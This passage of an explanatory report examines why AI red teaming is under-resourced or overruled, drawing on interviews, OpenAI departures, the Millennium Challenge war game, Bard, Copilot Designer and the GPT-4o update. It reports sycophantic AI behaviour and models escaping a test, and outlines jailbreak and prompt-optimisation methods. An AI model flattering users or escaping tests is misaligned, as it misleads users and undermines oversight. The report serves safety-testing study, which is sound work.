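A few days after the report appeared, David Robinson, a former member of OpenAI's safety team, made a broader complaint about the pace of launches. In three and a half years at the company, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on which test results require which safeguards. He wrote in an Atlantic essay explaining his resignation that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI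 safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

Twelve reports in three and a half years is an average of one every three and a half months. At that rate, a six-month test like GPT-4's would still be running at the next launch. A company can run tests in parallel only if it has enough testers, and the same people often still have to finish one report when the next model is ready to test.

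Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which rely on layers of backup and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. He criticised the culture in which his former colleagues made decisions, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quoted him as calling them smart and hard-working people who "try to make good choices".

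OpenAI answered that it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when necessary. It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. That week it had shelved a launch after the model failed safety tests, which supports its claim that it sometimes holds models back.

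Iterative deployment gives a company a legitimate reason to test briefly before release, because users will find much of what the testers missed. This works well enough when a flaw does little harm before someone reports it, such as a chatbot recommending the wrong restaurant, but badly when the first person to find the flaw can cause a catastrophe. Robinson thinks frontier models have reached the point where everyone should base their testing schedule on flaws that could be catastrophic.

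### Staff

Red teams are usually small. Ren and colleagues list red teams of four to fifty people, most with ten or fewer. The blue teams tend to be larger and better resourced. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. One participant's red team was four part-time interns.

It makes sense to employ more defenders than testers, because an attacker needs only one way into a system and defenders have to close all of them. The difference in rank probably matters more than the difference in numbers. A junior tester who reports a design flaw is pointing out a senior engineer's mistake, and the engineer's rank makes it easier to call the attack unrealistic or say the repair can wait. Ren and colleagues found that junior testers met more resistance when they tried to get people to act on their findings. A tester on the outnumbered team called the social pressure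 unavoidable.

Interns may have left by the time a fix is ready for retesting. Much of what a tester knows, such as which attacks nearly worked or which engineer will explain an odd result, never gets into a report and leaves with them.

A shortage of staff can also narrow the scope of testing. At a large social media platform, a team of four checked a system that wrote comments under users' posts. Each member monitored a separate set of keywords. They met to coordinate, but one of them told Ren and colleagues that their discussions stayed within the assigned keywords and had no broader goal. Dividing the work this way covers the list efficiently, but it leaves nobody responsible for a cruel comment that contains none of the keywords.

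The right expertise can be as scarce as staff. A company building an AI for psychological therapy brought in psychologists, who understood patients but not how generative AI works. Their clinical questionnaires were sound, but users often felt confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and some grew impatient with long ones. An engineer on the project told Ren and colleagues that his team had to shorten the questionnaires. Either group testing alone would probably have missed these problems.

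### The strain of the work

Testers who draw harmful output from a model also have to look at it. Images and video are the worst, especially for people who label violent or pornographic material all day. One participant compared labelling to sitting through psychological experiments for an hour or two at a time. Companies use the labels to help train automated filters that might later spare people this work.

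Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," one outsourced tester told Ren and colleagues. Testers supported each other informally or put up with the distress, and one felt that he was adding to his colleagues' distress. The therapy company treated its test users better. When one showed signs of distress, staff met the user in person and arranged for a counsellor to follow up, because they felt responsible for people who were helping them test the system.

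At one e-commerce company, the most distressing work gradually passed to women. A female tester there said men had outnumbered women when she joined. The male colleague who had introduced her to the team found that the pornographic output affected his sex life, and he resigned before she arrived. A manager said the work could harm men's health. Men who were uncomfortable with the work either moved to other tasks or quit. Managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to leave, and by the time of the interview women did all the testing for pornographic content.

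This is one woman's account of one team, but it shows how a company can keep a test running without making the work bearable. When people resign, managers have to ask what is wrong with the job. If they give it to people who are less likely to resign, they can avoid asking and leave the strain in place. Exhausted testers may also look less closely and stop sooner, though Ren and colleagues did not measure whether exhaustion affected what the testers found.

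### Turnover at the top

Low status and turnover reinforce each other. Organisations ignore findings from testers with little authority, so experienced testers leave for more valued work, and their replacements have even less authority. According to earlier research on responsible-AI workers, which Ren and colleagues cite, reorganisations also destroy institutional memory and the relationships people need to get a concern heard.

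Specialists at frontier developers earn far more and have more standing than Chinese interns, but they leave too. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work) had left. Many of them did research rather than red teaming, but OpenAI still lost people who could have judged whether a test was any good.

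Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three more safety employees. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. All three had done work close to testing. Balesni evaluated whether models behaved as intended, Wang helped lead the programme that set out the case for a model's safety, and Korbak was the technical contact for outside investigators after one of the summer's incidents.

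The three former employees alleged that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information. The public evidence does not settle who is right, but the effect the letter describes does not depend on the answer. The remaining staff cannot see the evidence either, and if they don't know which conduct led to the dismissals, they are each safest raising fewer concerns and talking to fewer outsiders. The clear written rule about working with outsiders that the letter asks for would help even if OpenAI's account is correct.

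### Computing power

Typing prompts into a chat window takes very little computing power, but more ambitious attacks take a lot. One university researcher told Ren and colleagues that harmful content had become subtler, and that effective attacks now required testers to train a special model on adversarial material. Another described using an optimisation algorithm on models whose workings he could see. The algorithm makes small changes to a prompt, checks whether each one brings the model closer to a forbidden answer, keeps the best and repeats the process. If a company doesn't let testers see inside the model, the algorithm has only the answers to work from and usually needs many more attempts, which increases the computing power required.

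Testers may need to repeat even simple attacks, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. If a failure appears in a fraction r of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n.

| How often the failure appears | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 30,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 95% |
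| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

Four testers who each make 200 attempts a day make 4,000 in a five-day week. That gives them a 33 per cent chance of seeing a failure that appears once in 10,000 attempts. A product that handles a million similar conversations a day would produce that failure about 100 times a day. A script can make 30,000 attempts much faster than the testers can, if the company gives them enough computing power.

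The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but good testers learn from earlier attempts. If a tester finds a wording that raises the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100, she needs only about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Skill can therefore make up for a shortage of computing power, and the reverse is partly true, but a team of part-time interns with a small allowance of chips lacks both.

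An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company (P3 in Ren and colleagues' study) thought that a company's market position determined how much it could spare for security. She said Microsoft was already ahead and could emphasise security. Baidu had moved early, had good relations with the government and did not need to worry about GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Companies trying to catch up, she said, thought of security as avoiding mistakes and keeping users.

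Her explanation is plausible for companies like her own, which have few chips and need all of them to compete. But she was judging Microsoft and Baidu from outside, and market leaders also have to choose how to use their chips. Computing time given to a testing team is time another team can't use, and at a frontier developer that other team might have used it to train the next model.

OpenAI's public promise of computing power illustrates the problem, although it was for safety research, not red teaming. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to research how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, Fortune later reported that the team never got what the company had promised. OpenAI disbanded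 the team in May 2024, the month both of its leaders left.

One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI safety team's departure is a fire alarm* describes him as struggling to get enough computing power to test the company's products. This slightly misrepresents his complaint, which was about research on future systems. The advocacy group also notes that, under their agreements with OpenAI, departing staff could lose millions of dollars in shares if they criticised the company. Leike therefore seems to have had a strong financial reason to keep quiet, which makes his complaint more credible. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason.

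OpenAI was then one of the best-supplied AI companies in the world, so P3's theory would predict plenty of computing power for safety. The reports suggest that a leading company may still refuse it when its rivals are close. They also show that a pledge means little if nobody outside can check it. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the stock of computing power its promise referred to, and the promise set no yearly amounts, so a manager could keep postponing a request for chips without breaking it outright.

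### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. The next day she added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and admitted that she should have asked for comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

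The two sides agree on much of what happened. Senior staff inside existing teams became responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI says these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. OpenAI reportedly called the change streamlining before it offered shares to the public, but the change came only weeks after the company's models had escaped from a test, when one might have expected OpenAI to strengthen a central team.

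Splitting the work by subject could improve some tests, because a biologist who works beside other biologists may notice a dangerous answer that a generalist would miss. But each group might report a tolerable result without anyone assessing the combined risk, or a specialist's findings might go first to a manager whose main job is to improve the model. Jain could guard against both problems if she has enough staff of her own and the authority to delay a launch, but neither OpenAI's statement nor the newspaper's report says whether she has them.

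OpenAI had dissolved other safety groups before. Besides the superalignment team, *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* mentions the team of Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence. When he resigned in October 2024, OpenAI broke up his team and moved its work to other departments. Repeated reorganisation makes it hard to track how much safety work a company does, even if the amount doesn't fall, because once a team is gone, nobody can compare its budget or staff from one year to the next.

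### Can automation make up for a short final test?

In its 2025 reply, OpenAI made a serious argument that the length of a final test is a poor measure of its quality if more of the testing is automated and continues throughout development. Automated attacks can run all night on every new version, so engineers learn of flaws early, when they are easier to fix, and the final test only has to check what has changed. Six months of testing in 2023 might have involved fewer attempts than a few days of testing does now.

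The Chinese interviews offer some support for this, because automation partly made up for a shortage of people on one red team. A tester needed large quantities of convincing misinformation to attack a model, but good examples were scarce, so he had ChatGPT rewrite each one in many versions. His whole team adopted the method. He told Ren and colleagues that the red team eventually began to lead the exercises in place of the blue team.

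Yet 11 of 15 testers in the study did not rely on the automated tools of the time, though they had high hopes for such tools. They described them as inaccurate, weak or unsuited to their work. Those complaints about quality are now out of date, as AI has become strong enough to help a red team. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to find a way into OpenAI's own systems, as 杨 reported.

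Even good tools have limits. One of the university researchers pointed out that a tool needs examples and principles from human experts before it can start on an unfamiliar subject. Automation works best on a known kind of failure, where the main task is to keep trying, as in the table above. It helps less with harms nobody has thought of yet, so a company that replaces an open-ended human test with a larger automated one may make more attempts but find fewer unexpected harms.

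People also have to check the results. Suppose a script makes a million attempts, and one in every 10,000 produces a real failure. An automated judge catches all 100 failures but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless answers. The testers then have about 10,100 alarms to read, which would take one person about 21 working weeks at five minutes each. A better judge would raise fewer false alarms, but if the company has shortened the test and cut the staff because the attacks are automatic, most alarms will go unread. The OpenAI employees who wrote to their executives had a similar worry, that the company was running tests without watching them properly.

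Most continuous testing also examines versions that the public will never use, which is a weakness. In its 2025 report the Financial Times raised the concern that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models and then released updated ones. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical. If so, the earlier results carry over and a short final check may be enough. But if late training has changed the model's behaviour, the earlier results may be misleading. Testers cannot know whether it has until they test the final version.

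A few days can be enough for a final test when people have examined a nearly identical model for months and have read the results. Even then, the testers may find something on the last day that they do not understand and need more time to investigate. OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o would have given them that time by letting the company launch an older model instead. The executives who told employees in 2026 that tests had to keep up with the release dates did not offer extra time.

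## Why leaders come to want the defenders to win

An executive who cuts a test short may never learn what it would have found. Sometimes testers find something serious during a test, and leaders must decide whether to let them continue. Every company hopes its defences will hold, but this becomes a problem when leaders can make that happen more easily by restraining the testers than by repairing the system.

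### The weather software

One of the testers Ren and colleagues interviewed in China, a 22-year-old they call P8, worked in a team of six at an outsourcing firm. The team attacked weather prediction software linked to an AI system.

The testers began by producing false but entertaining reports of weather disasters. Leaders reviewed the reports, liked them, and thought they could promote the product on social media and bring it more traffic. But P7, another outsourced tester, described a user survey which suggested that older people who encountered false information in an AI weather or disaster alert would be unlikely to trust the technology again.

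The testers then found a way into the systems behind the product, from which they could interrupt its core functions. The defenders could not fix the weakness because it lay in the software's basic design. Leaders ordered the testers to stop attacking. P8 described the leaders as furious and said, "They want the blue team to win." Several leaders also hinted that the testers' approach was unsustainable.

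The sequence of these events is not certain. The published quotation from P8 has three cuts, and in it he mentions the order to stop before he explains the flaw. Ren and colleagues interpret the order as a reaction to the flaw, which is plausible because the same leaders had enjoyed the earlier attack. But the leaders may have stopped the attacks for some other reason, and the testers may have understood only afterwards how deep the problem went.

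It is also unclear who ordered the test stopped. The study refers to "leadership" in its account of the incident and to "clients" in its discussion. P8's own bosses may have stopped the test to protect a contract, or the client may have refused a result it had paid for.

P7 felt pressure earlier, at the start of his test, when his boss implied that the red team should not be too harsh on the blue team. P7 took this as a warning. On the fifth day the boss hinted that they should let the blue team win, because this would avoid a lot of trouble later. The warning came before the testers had found much, so it can hardly have been a response to a particular flaw. The boss seems to have expected any serious defeat to cause trouble.

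P7 and P8 may have been describing the same project. This is an inference, but both were outsourced testers, both mentioned weather systems, and P8's team had six members, as did the red team on a government project that P7 described. If so, the study has two accounts of one dispute, which makes the dispute more credible but gives less reason to think such disputes are common.

P11, an engineer at a fashion technology company, described milder friction over an app that let people try on clothes and make-up virtually. In early tests the app fell short of Apple's App Store standards, which put everyone under pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. Asking the testers to be less strict would not have helped the director much, because the app still had to meet Apple's standards.

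### Why a successful attack is unwelcome

Ren and colleagues blame organisational resistance partly on sunk costs, the money and effort a company has already spent and cannot recover. The decision rule p·d·(q·L − F) > C omits sunk costs because a company that considered only future costs and benefits would ignore them. But they matter a great deal to the people who chose the design. A manager who agrees to rebuild part of a product has to admit that some of the earlier spending was wasted, and may have to explain why nobody noticed sooner.

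Defenders also get blamed when they lose. Red teamers usually grade the defenders' response, and this leads to blame-shifting, distrust and low morale, according to a practitioner's article that Ren and colleagues cite. The blame may be misplaced. In the weather case, the defenders could not have won by working harder, but a report of the break-in would still have made them look careless. A leader who calls off the attack spares them this, and may sincerely see it as looking after the staff.

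Leaders also depend more on the defenders than on the smaller red team. The defenders are usually the engineers who will build the next version, so their goodwill matters more to leaders than the goodwill of a few junior staff or contractors who will soon move on.

These pressures are hardest to resist when one manager is responsible for both testing the product and delivering it. In the invented example of a late discovery, the repair costs $12 million and leaving the flaw in place costs the company $15 million on average, so the company should make the repair. But if the manager expects to change jobs before half of that harm occurs, and so counts only $7.5 million of it, the repair looks more expensive than the flaw.

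This manager has to argue openly that the flaw can wait if somebody else controls the test, but a manager who also controls the test can tell the testers to stop before they have finished demonstrating the flaw. The manager need not lie to do this, and can say that the attack is unrealistic or that everyone has seen enough, which will sometimes be true.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

A much better documented case of leaders restraining a red team comes from the US military. In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a war game that combined real troops with computer simulations. *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), an account by one of the command's analysts, reports that the game involved 13,500 people and cost $250 million. The game, which Congress had required, was mainly meant to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces could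 end a war quickly by using superior information along with diplomatic and economic pressure.

The blue side represented American forces in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a Marine general, played the red side's leader, a rogue commander in the Gulf. Van Riper (2002) described what happened in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, a report dated 12 August, soon after play ended. The Pentagon released part of the report only in 2024, eleven years after a researcher at the National Security Archive (2024) requested it.

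Van Riper watched blue forces gather in the Gulf and received an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. He concluded that an attack was coming and struck first, from the air, sea and land. A retired naval officer who assessed the results judged that the blue side had lost major warships and amphibious ships. The game's controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of either type. Van Riper wrote that the controllers had started from the number of ships the blue side needed to continue and worked back to the losses.

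The controllers also limited what he could do before and after the strike. He rated how much each limit would distort the assessment of the military's new ideas.

| Restriction on the red side | Reason the controllers gave | Van Riper's rating of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| No major attacks at night, except in response to blue | Too few blue staff to play round the clock | Significant |
| No shooting down of a transport aircraft bringing in blue forces | The computer handling the deployment could not stop or change its run | Moderate to significant |
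| No chemical weapons | Their use did not fit the character he was playing; later, blue's response would have needed a higher level of secrecy | Significant |
| Orders to red units that bypassed him, from 29 July | Blue was not ready for its landings, and the simulation had to match the live events | Very significant |
| News reports that favoured blue | None | Minor |

He thought that from 29 July the blue side no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive enemy". On 5 August the blue side found it could not gather enough force to attack four disputed islands, so the controllers had the red side script a surrender on two of them. The blue side also failed to locate the red commander in the simulation. The controllers scripted the commander's whereabouts each day until his planned death on 9 August.

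Van Riper was not neutral, since these decisions took away his command. But his report is stronger evidence than a complaint from memory, because he rated several restrictions as minor and copied out the controllers' messages, including one in which they offered to open a corridor through the red side's defences.

General W. F. Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, gave the official defence in a Pentagon briefing that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said Van Riper had treated the event as an exercise, in which forces practise for war, when it was an experiment to assess new ideas. An experiment with live troops has fixed limits, and Kernan had certain transport aircraft for only 36 hours. A real force would have waited for chemical weapons to disperse or landed somewhere else, but he could do neither, so the controllers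 forbade the weapons. This explanation differs from the two Van Riper had heard, though all three may have been true.

Kernan agreed that the blue fleet had been sunk, but said the simulation had put it in an absurd position. Rules on commercial shipping confined the real ships to lanes near the shore, and the software moved their simulated counterparts to match. The navy protested that it would never fight so close to shore. The ships' simulated self-defences had also been attacking civilian traffic, and the organisers had switched some of them off.

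These faults make the sinking poor evidence of how a real fleet would have fared. Van Riper's naval expert had corrected for one of them, the failure of some blue missiles to shoot down weapons launched from aircraft, and found that the correction would have saved only one ship. It did not account for the fleet's position. The obvious remedy was to move the ships and replay the attack, and Kernan himself said that a simulation lets people stop, reset and try again. The faults did not justify controlling the red side's forces for the rest of the game.

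A month after the game ended, reporters asked Kernan whether cruise missiles had caused most of the losses, and he said he had not had an opportunity to assess this. If a red team's most alarming result is still unexamined after a month, its leaders may be more focused on explaining the result than on learning from it.

Kernan denied that anyone had fixed the outcome, and some evidence supports him. Before the game, according to DVIDS's *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories*, he expected some of the ideas to fail. Afterwards he put forward only two of the four main ideas and said the others needed more work, although a command that cared only about a favourable verdict could have approved all four. Myers also concluded that American forces could not yet conduct rapid decisive operations on the scale the military wanted.

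The game also had purposes that it could meet with a scripted enemy. A commander planned landings from an aircraft in flight, in contact with more than 400 planners and commanders, which showed that the communications worked but not that the landings would have succeeded against an enemy free to resist. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report* nonetheless called the event the most extensive and realistic assessment of its ideas so far. According to an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, the same 752-page report described the loss of an entire carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

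Like Kernan, a software company has a fixed date, expensive people waiting and several purposes for one event. Each concession to the schedule can be sensible by itself, but the losses add up. Van Riper thought that scripting the surrender of the two islands would have a moderate effect on the assessment, but that the cumulative effect of the scripting would be very significant.

### Why military red teams fail

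The following year, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how the military used red teams. Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), concluded that Millennium Challenge had been "more demonstration than experiment". Representatives of Joint Forces Command told the board that they needed to bring in red teams earlier, before people had invested large amounts of money, and with it their egos and careers, in a concept. This account, from the organisation that had run the game, supports the sunk-cost explanation.

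The board thought much of the difficulty lay in balancing independence against contact with the people under test. The bureaucracy can "capture" a red team, or the testers can give up their independence unprompted by trying to guess what their sponsor really wants. With a hint like the one P7 heard from his boss, they don't have to guess. But a team that has too little contact with the defenders and decision-makers becomes just another outside critic.

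A red team therefore needs what the board called "top cover", support from people senior enough to protect it when it raises unwelcome issues. Leaders need not accept every finding, but top cover should ensure that they consider the findings seriously. The board's best example was a navy programme that had been looking for weaknesses in America's nuclear missile submarines since the early 1970s. It had stable funding and access to the details of the submarines. It answered to a senior official outside the submarines' chain of management who could order corrections.

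In a company, the equivalent would be a safety executive who is not responsible for the launch and who decides whether an attack continues. Repairs would still have a cost, but the person who most wants to avoid it could not end the test alone.

The board also insisted that red teaming "is not a win or lose game", because defenders who lose can gain better skills and a stronger system. The leaders in the Chinese interviews evidently saw it as a game to win. Judging defenders by how quickly and thoroughly they repair flaws could change this, because an early defeat would then give them a chance to do well.

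To illustrate the danger of overruling a test, the board described a Japanese war game held in May 1942 to rehearse the attack on Midway. The presiding officer, Rear Admiral Ugaki, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. When someone asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague. Nobody prepared a better one, and the situation arose in the battle. Many officers had doubts about the plan but did not voice them. This account draws on a book that two Japanese officers published after the war, when they knew which warning had mattered, so it may make the missed lesson look more obvious than it was.

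The board based its advice on its members' experience and on briefings from existing red teams. It did not measure whether teams protected by senior leaders found more flaws or got more of them fixed. It also recognised that red teaming can do harm if it starts too early and too aggressively, because leaders may give up on a promising idea before it has had time to develop.

### Testers who know the defences too well

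The defenders can also win without leaders ordering it, through what Ren and colleagues call organisational inertia, where the red team finds little for reasons other than the system being safe.

One cause is familiarity. P5 explained that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults that follow from the training. They then fall into the developers' "defense trap" and become less creative. For example, if the developers have trained a chatbot to refuse requests for dangerous chemistry in several languages, testers who know this may spend their time trying more languages, while someone who doesn't might try a photograph of a handwritten question. P5 may have been describing what he had seen in others, because the study lists him as a university researcher, though it elsewhere uses him as an example of testers in industry.

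P13, an outside expert who tested a government chatbot, met a different obstacle. His manager told the testers to use their imaginations, because the engineers would already have blocked any working attack documented online. The advice has some merit, since testers have limited time and a new attack teaches the defenders more than one they have already stopped.

But the manager was assuming that known attacks no longer worked, which is something a test should check. Engineers may have missed a published attack, or blocked one wording of it and left others open, and a later update can undo a repair. Published attacks are also the ones that an ordinary troublemaker is most likely to try first. With little effort, a company can run the known attacks automatically after every update and leave the testers free to look for new ones. If it doesn't run them, telling testers to be original protects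 the defenders from the test results most likely to embarrass them.

Telling defenders what to expect can narrow a test in a similar way. Ren and colleagues observe that when defenders see a list of attack types in advance, they strengthen the system against those types, and the testers then feel pressure to produce something new. The company benefits because the system becomes safer against the listed attacks, but it learns little from the test about attacks that are not on the list. The study also recommends such lists as a cure for inertia, because they help testers compare and combine strategies and notice gaps. Lists can serve this purpose without narrowing the test if the testers use them to plan and the defenders do not see the plan.

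Keeping testers ignorant of the defences might avoid these problems, and the US missile defence programme did this for over a decade. It repeatedly gave about half a dozen young officers and civilians, most of them recent engineering graduates, a problem in defeating missile defences, but no classified information about the American system. They often built working devices from commercial parts, and several of these worked in flight tests, but the Defense Science Board was unsure whether the testers had much effect on the programme. Their ignorance made them realistic attackers, but it also left them far from the people who could act on their results.

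Close work between attackers and defenders has benefits. Testers who know a system waste less time on attacks that cannot work, and they can describe flaws in terms engineers can use. The same review describes another kind of missile defence red team, which continuously exchanged detailed information with the designers to find weaknesses in their assumptions. The board approved of the idea but found it had been hard to sustain. The agency's director was trying to improve it with a third group, a "white team", that managed the exchange.

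P7's experience also suggests that a red team under pressure need not stay weak. His red team came to lead the exercises after it adopted his method of mass-producing misinformation. He may have meant that the testers were succeeding more often or that they were setting the direction of the exercises, and he may have been talking about a different project. In either sense, a better method had given the red team some of the standing it had lacked because of its rank and numbers. But the testers exchanged these ideas within the red team, so the episode does not show that working closely with defenders would have had the same effect.

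### When it is right to stop a test

Testers should sometimes stop an attack. If the weather software was already supplying public forecasts, interrupting it could have left people without a storm warning, and even a careful employer would have told the testers to leave it alone. It is unclear from P8's account whether the public depended on the system at the time. Testers should also stop if they reach real customers' private data or another company's computers, or if their work endangers someone's health.

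A company may also stop an attack once testers have shown that they can get into a system, since repeating it may add nothing. Lack of time is a weaker reason to stop, though every test has to end at some point. If time runs out, the company should record what the testers did not try, so that nobody later mistakes an unfinished test for a clean result.

What an organisation does after restricting a red team usually shows whether its reason was genuine. The Defense Science Board understood that Millennium Challenge was supposed to document when and why the controllers restricted the red team, and what further analysis this made necessary. A company that stops an attack on its live system can likewise record the flaw and the reason for stopping, and let the testers continue on a separate copy. After the repair, they can attack again.

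This costs money, and a copy may not behave exactly like the original, especially if the original depends on physical equipment. But it addresses any sincere worry about safety. If P8 was right that his leaders wanted the blue team to win, a safe copy would not have satisfied them, because the red team could have won there too.

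## When a finding changes a release and when it is overruled

Testers depend on other people to act on their findings, and the people who decide on a release rarely watch the attacks. A tester writes up what happened, and a team leader groups the report with similar ones and rates how serious the problem is. A head of safety then condenses several teams' results into a page or two, which executives read alongside benchmark scores, trial users' reactions, the launch date and news of competitors.

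A finding can sound less serious each time someone summarises it, even if every summary is true. Suppose that in three of 40 test conversations, a chatbot tells a user with chest pains to lie down and wait. The team leader may write "occasional unsafe medical advice", and the summary for executives may mention "remaining accuracy problems". Executives do need summaries, but this one gives them little reason to delay a launch.

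Executives who take a finding seriously can delay or cancel the release, add safeguards, or limit who can use the product, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

### Google's Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The following month, Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported on warnings employees gave before the launch, drawing on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees. One employee who tried Bard wrote that its instructions for landing a plane would often lead to a crash, and another wrote that its scuba diving advice could kill. A third posted the message "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch", which nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed.

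Members of Google's responsible-innovation team also concluded in a formal risk evaluation that Bard was not ready. Bloomberg's sources said that Jen Gennai, who led the team, overruled the evaluation. The New York Times had reported earlier that month that she removed the recommendation against launching and played down the risks.

Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said that because Bard was an experiment, it was not the reviewers' job to say whether it should launch. She said she had corrected mistaken assumptions, added more risks to the list and passed it to senior leaders from product, research and business. Those leaders approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

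The two sides disagree about whether Gennai weakened the evaluation. Her answer suggests, however, that the leaders received a list of risks without being told that the reviewers, who had examined the product most closely, would not have released it.

Google had a reasonable case for a limited launch. Every chatbot of the time invented facts, and the number of people who viewed a complaint does not measure how often Bard failed. But calling Bard an experiment also lowered the standard it had to meet, and the label did not make bad advice about scuba diving any less dangerous.

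### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's AI in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing back, he posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He said Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did. Both companies later said his technique did not get past their safety systems.

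Jones kept testing, and in March 2024 he took his complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, Microsoft's board and the television network CNBC. He no longer needed any special technique, because ordinary requests produced images of sexualised women beside car crashes and of teenagers with assault rifles. He said he had urged Microsoft for three months to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to add a warning and give the app an adult rating.

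Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had strong internal channels for investigating and fixing problems. According to CNBC, the Copilot team was receiving more than 1,000 pieces of feedback a day, and Jones said the team only had the resources to deal with the worst. Two days after its first story, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts, but others still produced violent images.

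Microsoft may already have been working on those blocks. If it was not, a news story led it to do in two days part of what Jones, an employee, had failed to achieve in three months. That would mean the fix was easy and Jones lacked the standing to get it done.

Timing also worked against him. An unanswered finding can delay a launch, because the company still has to decide to release the product. After launch, the product stays on sale until somebody decides to withdraw it, so a manager can reject a finding by not replying.

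### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published a much fuller account of its own mistake. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

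OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a longer review, dated 2 May. Developers train such a model partly by rewarding it for good answers, and one change in the update was to count users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings towards that reward. OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked harmless, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

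The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks before launch. Automated tests of its behaviour mostly looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, those who got the update seemed to like it. Specialists in model behaviour also talked to it, and some said it felt slightly off.

Specialists doing informal spot checks were uneasy about the update, so OpenAI considered holding it back, but launched it because users had responded well. The spot checks were separate from red teaming, which OpenAI reserved for frontier models and risky new products. Some of the specialists were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it.

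By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and the next day it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was overruling the specialists on the basis of automated tests and A/B tests.

The users' approval in the A/B test could not show whether the model was good for them. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in such a test. Ratings of the same kind had also helped to train the update, so the test confirmed only that the model pleased users, as it had been trained to do.

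Delaying the update for a few days to find out what felt wrong would have done OpenAI little harm, because the old version was working and OpenAI expected the update to be subtle. OpenAI still had some reason to discount a vague complaint, since a company that held back every update some specialist disliked would seldom release anything.

Before this episode, OpenAI had used tests of misbehaviour such as deception mainly to track progress, and the results did not directly block a launch. In the review, it promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the user tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy to its launch tests, give more weight to spot checks, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

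### Why OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra

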